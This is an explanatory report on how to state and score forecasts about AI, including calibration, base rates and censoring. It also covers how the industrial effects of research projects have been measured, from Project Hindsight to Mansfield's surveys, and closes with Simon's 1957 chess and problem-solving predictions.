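# How accurate past predictions about AI have been, and what base rates they give

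## How a forecast is stated and scored

People have predicted dates for advances in artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. Some predictions are for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work of people in general. Others are for narrower feats, such as beating the world chess champion, or for the year when a method would be in everyday use. Sceptics cite past failures as a reason to discount the newest predictions, and their opponents reply that those failures prove little. Settling the dispute takes care because few forecasters wrote their predictions so that others could check them.

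Many older predictions are about symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field until roughly the late 1980s. A symbolic program uses symbols and rules that people write, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". Today's chatbots rely mainly on patterns learned from data.

An expert system is a symbolic program for one narrow task. Its builders interview specialists and write what they learn as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The program then applies the rules to a case, such as a patient's test results.

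A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for memory, learning and decision-making that is meant to support all of an agent's thinking, including arithmetic, conversation and driving a car. Soar and ACT-R are two long-running examples.

### From a claim to a forecast

"Machines will soon do office work" is typical of past predictions about AI. It can't be scored, because "soon" sets no deadline and "do office work" could mean that a program drafts a letter or that an accountancy firm needs no accountants. In this report, a *forecast* is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, with or without a probability. The *resolution criterion* is the written test used after that date to decide whether the event happened.

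Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported the interview on 13 February 2026, so the window closes around August 2027. The quoted forecast has a deadline but no probability and no test for "fully automated".

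To finish the job one needs a number that somebody will publish. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026 the share that had done so stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A forecast built on that survey could read as follows (the 30% and the 60% are inventions for the example):

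> There is a 60% probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least 30% of US businesses will report that they used AI in some business function in the past two weeks. The forecast is correct if the Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives any national estimate of 30.0% or more for a period that ends on or before that date. If the Census Bureau changes the question or ends the survey first, the forecast is void.

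A forecast of AI adoption needs to name its measure, because different measures give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025: about 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Even within the Census survey, the figure depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports 18% of firms, but 32% when larger employers are given more weight. A forecast of "30% adoption" that didn't name a measure would already have been true on some of these measures and far from true on another.

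The clause about a changed question guards against a problem that arose in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes to the new wording rather than a surge in use. Without the clause, a forecast that adoption would reach 15% by the end of that year would have been scored as correct because the question changed.

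A precise forecast may not test the broader claim behind it, though. The forecast above is about firms that use AI at all, so a firm where one clerk consults a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its accounts. The forecast could come true and lend Suleyman very little support. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, requires a question's title to match its resolution conditions, and "AI takes over office work" would be a bad title for this one. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, thinks the difficulty is worse for AI than for most subjects. He reports that a colleague knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The "share of labour automated" is also hard to define, because a restaurateur may design a new menu and a new kind of restaurant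 around the machines without automating any existing job as it stands.

A forecasting question passes the "clairvoyance test" if a person who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which scored political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them reaching 25 years ahead. Many questions fail this test. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021, in which the two bettors needed an arbiter to decide what the words meant. Careful editing reduces such problems but does not remove them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*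 that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

### Capability, deployment and effect

Suleyman's remarks also treat two events as one. He expects "human-level performance" on most professional tasks, and in the next sentence he says the tasks will be fully automated. A system shows a capability when it first does the task, even if it does so only once or only in a laboratory. *Deployment* comes when people other than the developers use the system regularly in real work. An *effect on an industry* is a change in the industry's products, methods, costs or output that would have happened later or not at all without the project.

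Forecasts of AI capabilities, deployment and outcomes each need their own date and their own kind of evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a chain in which computing resources become the behaviour of a working system, which then produces outcomes through people and institutions. Test scores are evidence about the system's behaviour. Measuring effects on productivity and quality of work requires field experiments, which laboratory scores cannot replace. The Census figures are evidence of deployment, but a firm can use AI every week without producing more or charging less.

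Different readings of the same forecast can come true months or decades apart. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" might refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those events fall months apart. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people, so a grader who chooses the meaning afterwards also decides whether the forecast was right.

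### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast stated as a probability can be graded more finely than right or wrong. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If a forecaster gives 90% to each of three events and only one happens, the score is (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81)/3 = 0.54, much worse than answering 50% each time. Answering 30% each time would have given (0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.22.

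The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and the squared difference achieves this. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so exaggerated confidence and exaggerated doubt both worsen the expected score. Brier's version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.

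Good calibration alone is of little use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. In the three-event example, refinement is 0.22 whether the forecaster says 90% or 30%, because every event gets the same number. The calibration error is 0.32 at 90% and almost nothing at 30%. Among the real forecasters, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, while their calibration errors were 0.002 and 0.003. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from distinguishing likely proliferators from unlikely ones.

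Three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Bosse and colleagues note that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. By a rough calculation, if the true chance is 70% each time, the 70% forecaster gains an average of 0.01 per question over the 60% forecaster, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Hardly anyone has published that many dated predictions about AI.

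### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an event happened. The *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and the choice can matter more than the counting. Tetlock and colleagues asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and listed 21 candidates in each of two rounds. Over 25 years the answer was yes for five of the 42 entries (India once, Pakistan and North Korea twice each), a base rate of 12%. The lists left out countries like Iceland and Fiji. If each round had included all of the roughly 200 states, the same five cases would have given a base rate of about 1%.

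Base rates also show how hard a set of questions was. A forecaster who gives the base rate *p* every time gets a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and about 0.10 for the proliferation questions. A score of 0.10 would be good on the first set, but on the second it would only match repeating the base rate, so scores on different questions can't be compared directly. For AI, the reference class might be earlier AI projects or new technologies in general, and their base rates may differ.

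### Forecasts that have not come due

*Censoring* is the gap in a record that exists because nobody can yet judge the forecasts with later dates. Suppose that 30 people predicted human-level AI in each of three years. Each time, ten predicted it within 10 years, ten within 30 and ten within 60. Suppose also that no such machine exists at the end of 2026.

| Year of prediction | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years | Failures so far |
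|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 10 failed (due 1975) | 10 failed (due 1995) | 10 failed (due 2025) | 30 |
| 1985 | 10 failed (due 1995) | 10 failed (due 2015) | 10 open (due 2045) | 20 |
| 2005 | 10 failed (due 2015) | 10 open (due 2035) | 10 open (due 2065) | 10 |

Half of the 60 failures are ten-year predictions, and half date from 1965, although each group made up only a third of all the predictions. Every year had the same mix of predictions by construction, so the list of failures is not evidence that predictors are rash or that the early ones were the rashest. The list also cannot contain a success, because the event has not occurred. If the machine arrives in 2040, 20 of the 90 predictions will have been right, and if it never arrives, none will, but the score at the end of 2026 is 0 out of 60 either way. Only the 1965 row is complete, and a fair comparison of short and long predictions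 would have to use only complete rows. An argument of this kind has been made against Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's collection of predicted AI dates.

Censoring has also affected real research. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement is often cited for the claim that accuracy falls toward chance about five years out. But Muehlhauser notes that when the book appeared, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones. Tetlock and colleagues could later score 25-year forecasts because they had numbers attached. The last of these came due in 2022, and the proliferation specialists did better than a forecaster using the true base rates would have. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

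### Why most old predictions have no score

Most historical predictions about AI came without a probability, and many had no criterion for judging whether they came true, so they can't be scored with the formula. Muehlhauser had the same problem when he tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been across all subjects. He concluded mainly that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises, and he gives seven reasons.

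Vagueness is at the top of Muehlhauser's list of problems. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a measurement. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to score, because the data may be missing. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the graders found two sources that disagreed, one of which started at age 15.

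Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they were 50% sure of each and poorly if they were 90% sure, but old forecasts rarely include the forecaster's level of confidence. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because readers can misinterpret them. The notes to the Open Philanthropy review repeat a story that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy apparently took it as encouragement. A grader could treat every "will" as 100%, but the Brier score would then just be the share of predictions that were wrong, and it would penalize forecasters who write plainly as if they had claimed certainty.

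The other obstacles would remain even if every forecast came with a number. Old exercises seldom include a simple baseline, so an accurate forecaster may just have picked easy questions. Incentives were weak, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Few studies can show which methods made a forecaster accurate, and it is unclear how well results from one kind of question apply to another, such as the forecasts Muehlhauser needed as a grantmaker.

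Open Philanthropy paid for a study of several hundred old forecasts, and the study's grading problems are a warning to anyone who grades AI predictions. The graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been in place since 1972. They also assigned timing errors to forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant energy source in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

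If an AI prediction gives a date but no probability, a grader can still check whether the event happened by that date and, if it happened later, how many years late it was. But the grader has to supply the criterion for what counts as the event, which the predictor never wrote, and decide whether the prediction was about capability, deployment or effect.

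## How to tell whether a research project has affected an industry

An effect on an industry is harder to check than a capability or a deployment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Researchers have tried to measure these effects since the 1960s, mostly for weapons, drugs and electronics, and their answers depend heavily on how they worded the question.

### Five grades of effect

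"Affected" can mean anything from a trial in one warehouse to lower freight prices across a continent. The table separates five claims that the word can cover. Its figures are examples, and a forecaster would choose figures to suit the industry.

| Grade | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A firm outside the project tries the system on real work for a limited time | A contract, or a statement by the firm |
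| Sustained deployment | One firm relies on the system for at least 12 months and pays for it from its operating budget | Confirmation from the firm after the 12 months |
| Adoption | A stated share of firms, such as 10% of freight carriers, use the system regularly | A survey with a published question and sample |
| Measured change | Cost, quality or output at the adopting firms differs from its earlier level | Operating records from before and after |
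| Net effect | The change is larger than the one that would have happened without the project | A comparison with sites, firms or software that lack the system |

A pilot shows only that somebody thought the system was worth trying. The next grade requires 12 months of use funded from an operating budget, which excludes systems that continue only because of a research grant or one manager's enthusiasm. Adoption figures need a stated denominator, such as carriers or freight, because 10% of carriers may carry 1% or 60% of the freight.

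A forecast about a whole industry has to state how large a change must be and how many firms it must reach, because a measured change can occur at a single firm. A saving of $10 million a year matters a great deal to one company, but it is only 0.005% of costs in an industry that spends $200 billion a year.

In the strict sense, a research project has affected an industry only if it had a net effect, meaning a change that would not have happened without it. A carrier's costs can fall in the year it installs a new system because fuel got cheaper, or because the new manager who bought the system also closed two half-empty depots.

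### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a parcel carrier that plans its routes by hand installs a planning system that came out of an AI research project, and its costs fall by $40 million a year. The carrier could have bought ordinary route-planning software instead, which would have saved $30 million a year, so the project accounts for $10 million of the annual savings. Economists call the imagined world without the project the *counterfactual*, and *attribution* means working out how much of a change the project caused.

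The $10 million may still be too high. If the new system costs $4 million a year more to run than ordinary software, the gain falls to $6 million a year. If the makers of ordinary software would have caught up after two years, the carrier gains $12 million in total, however long it keeps the system. The estimate could also be too low. If there had been no ordinary software to buy in the first two years, the project would deserve credit for the whole $40 million in each of them, minus the system's running costs.

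To estimate what would have happened without the new system, the carrier could install it at half of its depots, chosen at random, and use ordinary software at the others. It could also run both programs on last year's orders and compare the routes, although this would not account for drivers who ignore the planned routes. Once every depot has the system, a grader has to compare the carrier with similar firms that never bought it. This is weaker evidence, because firms that buy new systems early may be better run in other ways.

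A vendor that compares its system with hand-planned routes will report a saving of $40 million, which is accurate but four times the project's contribution. The savings claimed for XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, may overstate its contribution in the same way.

Credit is harder to assign when a gain depends on more than one component. Suppose the carrier's system combines a cognitive architecture with a learned model that predicts demand, and the extra $10 million disappears if the carrier removes either one. By the test used so far, each component accounts for the full $10 million, which adds up to $20 million, twice what the carrier gained. The right division of credit cannot be calculated from these figures, so a forecaster has to choose a rule in advance.

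### Product, code, people and ideas

Firms may buy or license a project's product, as some did with Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as symbolic rules. But a project can also change an industry without selling it anything. Other developers may reuse its code in their own products, whose customers may never hear of the project. Students and staff take what they learned to new employers, and people can build new systems around the project's ideas, as with the tutoring software based on ACT-R.

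Most measures pick up only some of these routes:

| Measure | Product | Code | People | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and licence counts | Yes | Only if reuse needs a licence | No | No |
| Surveys of firms' use of AI | Only if they name the system | No | No | No |
| Records of which programs use which software | Partly | Yes, for public code | No | No |
| Career histories of former staff | No | No | Yes | Partly |
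| Patents that cite the project's papers | No | No | No | Partly |
| Interviews with research managers | Yes | Partly | Partly | If they remember the source |
| Tracing a product's history backwards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A grader who counts only customers will underrate a project that influenced an industry mainly through people and ideas. But influence through ideas is the easiest kind to exaggerate. Two groups often arrive at similar designs independently, so a resemblance between a 1985 program and a 2025 product doesn't show that anyone at the company had read about the program.

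### Tracing weapons and inventions back to research

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and in the mid-1960s it wanted to know what it had got for the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of engineers analyzed 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. For each one, the team looked for technology that earlier equipment for the same job had lacked. The engineers then used interviews to trace each idea from its user back to the person who first had it.

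The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and could assign 686 of them to a Defense Department budget category. Only 9% fell under research, and the rest fell under development, engineering and support. 61% of the events were aimed at the needs of a specific system. Many readers took this to suggest that basic research had contributed little to modern weapons.

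The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them. Some of the events it records date from the 1850s. The history of ferrites, ceramic magnets that served as early computer memory, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than half a century before their first commercial use in computers. About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, meaning work done for knowledge with no particular application in view.

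Much of the gap between 9% and 70% comes from the time windows. Hindsight's teams concentrated on work done after 1945. Engineers had essentially finished developing one of the systems, the Hound Dog missile, in 1959, so a relevant discovery had to fall within those 14 years. The teams found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The 1945 cut-off therefore excluded far more of the undirected research than of the research aimed at specific problems.

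The TRACES data allow a rough check of how much the window matters. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 are non-mission research. About 70% of those non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year window would leave 21. Even if all 30 of the other events fell inside the window, non-mission research would still make up 21 of 51 events, or 41%. With a ten-year window, the same calculation gives at least 26%. The window can therefore explain a large part of the gap between 70% and 9%, but not all of it.

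The choice of cases probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Hindsight's teams asked what had improved between one weapon and the next, while the Science Foundation's researchers asked where a new invention had come from. Hindsight's teams also classed the development of a new material as technology if a device needed it, whereas the other study's looser definitions could put similar work under non-mission research.

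Each agency's study favoured the kind of research the agency funded. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the Defense Department and calls the Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific". But Hindsight's final report is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its director, Raymond Isenson, wrote that his data did not support any valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important advances came before the period he studied.

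A grader of AI projects must also decide how long after a project to keep counting its influence. A 20-year limit would exclude a 1980s cognitive architecture even if it influenced a product of the 2020s through a chain of papers and former students. With no limit, almost any old project can be linked to some later product.

Counting events can also miss the benefits of training people. In Hindsight, more than 90% of the identified contributors had degrees in science or engineering, and Isenson thought their training had been the main benefit of undirected research. None of the 710 events records that training, because a university course didn't meet his definition of an event.

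Differences in record-keeping can also distort the results. Firms readily gave reports showing their contributions to the team studying the Minuteman II missile. Government laboratories had often lost the staff who remembered the work, and had less to gain from looking for the records. Isenson estimated that his teams had documented a third to a half of the events a more thorough search would have found. A large company with good archives and a publicity department would have the same advantage over a university project that ended in 1995.

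One of Hindsight's aims was an index that would compare the cost of research with the value it added to a weapon, but Isenson never managed to put a value on the research. He reported that more than 80% of the events had found uses in more than one weapon system, and that the advances in a weapon worked together, which made it hard to say what each was worth. In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared weapons with others that had done similar jobs 10 to 20 years before. Most of the improvement came from many innovations acting together, and only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon.

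Both tracing studies started from equipment and inventions that worked, so neither can supply a base rate for research projects. If 9% of the events behind successful weapons were research, that does not mean 9% of research projects end up in a weapon. To find that share, someone would have to list every project funded in, say, 1950 and follow them all forward. Isenson considered studying failures but decided they were too hard to define. His example was the Navaho missile, which never entered service but was, he wrote, "a most prolific source of useful technology".

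### Asking firms what they could not have made

An investigator can ask firms directly what they could have developed without the research, rather than reconstruct the history. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Mansfield took a random sample of 76 large American companies in seven manufacturing industries. He asked each company's research managers which of the products and processes it introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without recent academic research, or only with a delay of a year or more. Research counted as recent if it was at most 15 years old when the product appeared.

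The answer was 11% of new products and 9% of new processes. For products, the figure was 27% in the drug industry, 11% in information processing and 1% in oil. On average, about seven years passed between the academic finding and the first sale.

Small changes in the wording produce quite different results. The firms said that academic research had given "very substantial aid" to a further 8% of their products, which they could have made without it. Counting those would raise the total to 19%. Mansfield also cites an earlier study of 121 innovations from the same industries, in which about 7% came from inventions conceived at universities. The figures differ partly because a university can provide a necessary finding or instrument without inventing the product. He thought that universities had made perhaps 10% or 15% of drug discoveries, although 27% of new drugs had depended on their recent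 research.

Mansfield then estimated what academic research was worth to society, assuming that without it new products would have arrived later rather than never. The firms believed the delay would have averaged at least nine years. He assumed eight, counted only the benefits from those eight years, and got an annual return of 28%. The return fell to 23% when he left out products that had only received substantial aid from the research, and to 10% when he instead assumed that customers gained nothing from the new products. The eight-year limit matters for AI projects because a rival may need far less time to reproduce a result.

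These figures rest on managers' opinions about what would have happened without recent academic research. Some companies took considerable care over their answers, while others gave rough estimates. The questions were also about academic research as a whole, so the 11% is not the chance that a given project was indispensable. An oil or drug company would be in serious difficulty without any recent university science, but if one laboratory had never existed, another might have published the same finding a few months later.

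Later surveys produced similar percentages. Mansfield (1998), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. The share was again above 10% for products and processes, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. Beise and Stahl, in *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, surveyed 2,300 companies. Fewer than a tenth of the innovating firms had introduced anything between 1993 and 1995 that they would not have developed without public research, and these products brought in about 5% of all sales of new products. The German and American percentages measure different things, since one is a share of firms and the other a share of products and processes.

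### Citations, charts and case studies

Researchers can search for links on a much larger scale with patent records than with interviews. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones combined 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles and measured the shortest chain of citations between them. An article cited by a patent is one step away, and an older article cited by that article is two steps away. They found that 61% of patents lead back to at least one article, and that 80% of articles with at least one citation lead forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps.

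If 80% of cited articles connect to some patent, finding such a connection for a particular AI project is weak evidence that the project affected an industry. A direct citation from a patent is better evidence, but the patent's lawyer or examiner may have added it, and many patents never lead to a product. Software firms can also use an idea without patenting anything.

The US National Academies have charted how computing research turned into industries, in a series that includes the National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003). For each field, such as computer graphics or databases, a chart shows university research, industrial research and commercial products as parallel lines over time. Arrows between the lines mark where people and ideas crossed over, and a change in the line for products marks when the field became a billion-dollar industry. People call the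 charts "tire tracks" because of how they look.

The National Academies' 2020 successor report, *Information Technology Innovation*, emphasizes that old research can become important again after decades, as work on neural networks did. The charts show well that a field had several sources and that influence ran in both directions. They don't show how large each contribution was or what would have happened without it. They also start with industries that exist, so, like the weapons studies, they miss projects that led nowhere.

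The British government ties university funding partly to effects outside academia. Its Research Excellence Framework defines impact as an effect on, or a change or benefit to, the economy, society, culture, policy, health, the environment or quality of life. For the 2021 round, universities submitted 6,781 case studies. Each had to show that the research made a distinct and material contribution, meaning that without it the impact would have been much smaller or would not have happened. Panels graded the impacts on their reach and significance.

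That test comes close to the net effect in the table of grades, and it covers influence through ideas as well as products. But universities wrote the case studies themselves, chose their best examples and stood to gain money from high grades. The research also had to date from 2000 or later, and the impact had to fall between August 2013 and the end of 2020. A university could not have submitted an effect that rested only on a 1980s cognitive architecture, however large the effect was.

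### Why adoption and activity are not enough

Counting users is much easier than estimating a net effect, so most published numbers measure adoption. Even adoption figures depend on how the survey question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question, which almost immediately raised the measured share of firms using AI by seven or eight percentage points. Change in the economy over the next eight months added only about four more, bringing the share to 22% by July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

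A survey of this kind would be a poor test of whether a particular research project has affected an industry, even if its wording never changed, because a firm's answer doesn't show whose research its software came from.

Organizations that exist to promote innovation tend to measure what they do, such as how many projects they undertake, rather than what they achieve. *How Do You Measure Innovation*, by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reports that outcomes made up less than 20% of the measures such organizations used. MITRE explains that following an innovation into regular use takes a lot of effort, and the result may not appear for a year or more.

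In software development, activity can grow much faster than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Taking the largest estimate, each unit of coding activity would yield less than half as many releases as before. A forecast that AI would "more than double programmers' output" would be right or wrong depending on whether output means code, finished programs or programs that people want.

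A 30% rise in releases is still a substantial result. Unlike an activity count alone, it is evidence of a change in what developers produce. To judge the effect on the software industry, a grader would also need to know whether the extra programs were good and whether customers paid for them.

### A criterion for a cognitive architecture in logistics

Almost every word in "A cognitive architecture will have affected logistics by 2030" needs a definition before the sentence can count as a forecast. The draft below uses Soar as the architecture. Its thresholds are invented, and set high enough that neither a pilot nor one satisfied customer would meet them.

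> Will systems that run Soar save at least five logistics companies a combined $100 million or more, in 2026 dollars, during any 12 consecutive months ending by 31 December 2030, compared with the best software without Soar that was on sale when those months began? Each company must use its system in daily work throughout the 12 months, and Soar's developers must not own any of the five. Logistics means the transport, storage or delivery of physical goods for civilian customers, including work that a retailer or manufacturer does for itself. The judges subtract any extra cost of running the system and exclude savings that came with later deliveries or more damaged goods. The estimated saving must come from a randomized or gradual introduction, a comparison with similar sites, or a test of both systems on the same orders, and the judges use the lower end of any range. A system that combines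 Soar with other software, such as a language model or an optimizer, counts only if Soar's code, or code descended from it, makes decisions in daily operation. For these hybrid systems, the judges also estimate how much of the saving the company would lose if it replaced Soar with ordinary control code and kept everything else, and they credit Soar with the smaller of the two amounts. Systems that use Soar's ideas without its code do not count. The evidence must be public by 31 December 2031 and come from peer-reviewed studies, audited accounts, government evaluations, or reports by evaluators with no financial interest in Soar or the companies that use it. A claim by a vendor or customer is not enough by itself. Before the question opens, the organizer appoints three judges: a logistics economist, a researcher on cognitive architectures and a person with experience of resolving forecasts.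 None of them may work for Soar's developers, hold a financial interest in a system that uses Soar, or forecast on the question. They decide by majority, publish their reasons by 31 March 2032, and answer "no" if the accepted evidence does not establish that Soar met the threshold.

The parcel carrier in the earlier example would contribute $6 million a year after running costs, so reaching the threshold would take 17 such carriers. A forecaster who thinks the threshold is too strict can lower it, as long as they do so before anyone knows the result.

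Under the default in the last sentence, the judges would have to say no if nobody published an acceptable study, even if Soar had saved the industry $200 million. A forecaster should therefore allow for the chance that nobody measures the savings. The extra year for evidence makes it more likely that a study will appear in time, since one covering savings made in 2030 could hardly be published before that year ends.

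The hybrid rule will probably apply in many cases, because a new logistics system built on Soar would likely also contain learned models. Suppose a system saves $10 million more than the best alternative, with a language model planning the routes and Soar only deciding which exceptions to pass to a human. If replacing Soar with ordinary control code would reduce the saving by $2 million, Soar gets credit for $2 million. The rule does not divide the other $8 million among the remaining components, so it avoids the problem that caused Hindsight's index to fail.

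The criterion deliberately excludes influence through people and ideas. If former Soar researchers built a routing system from scratch and it halved delivery costs everywhere, the judges would answer no, even though Soar had helped train those researchers. A forecaster who cares about that kind of influence would need a separate question. Following Mansfield's survey, the forecaster could ask research managers at the largest logistics firms whether any system they rely on would have arrived at least a year later without Soar.

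## Early symbolic programs and the predictions of 1957 to 1973

The best-known early forecasts about AI had deadlines but no resolution criteria like the one drafted above for Soar. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, announced four of them in November 1957 in a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell, which they published in 1958. They based the forecasts on a handful of programs, including one of their own.

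### What the first programs did

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, to choose which steps to try. Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that it proved 38 of 52 theorems, and that a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics.

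The General Problem Solver followed in the late 1950s and was not limited to logic. It compared the current situation with the goal and picked a tool that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't use the tool yet, making the tool usable became the next goal. In Stewart's *Omni Interview* (1994), Simon explained the method with a trip to an airport 20 miles away. You need a taxi to cover the distance, and a telephone to get the taxi. The problems the program actually solved were puzzles, such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

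Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) includes extracts from Simon's talk that also mention other people's programs. One could tell an O from an A, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a third designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". A year later, he, Newell and Shaw wrote that reaching the problem-solving power they had in mind required only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

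### Four forecasts for 1967

The first forecast was that a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. By the deadline in November 1967 a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could beat some amateurs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*), 29 and a half years after the deadline. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four.

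Strictly speaking, Deep Blue never became champion. Sullivan (1997) graded all four forecasts in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and pointed out that no major chess organization had recognized the match as a title match. But the clause about the rules suggests that Simon meant playing strength, and Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player.

Deep Blue also used a different approach from the one Simon had extrapolated. His early programs imitated human players, who consider only a few well-chosen moves. In 1994 he told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, while the best chess computer examined 50 million positions before each move. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs. Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) cite claims by members of the Deep Blue team that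 this knowledge had improved a great deal in the year before the machine won.

Sceptics were also wrong about chess. Around 1973 the chess player David Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and that no program would even reach International Master before the turn of the century. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reports that Levy had changed his mind by 1979, after a hard match against a program.

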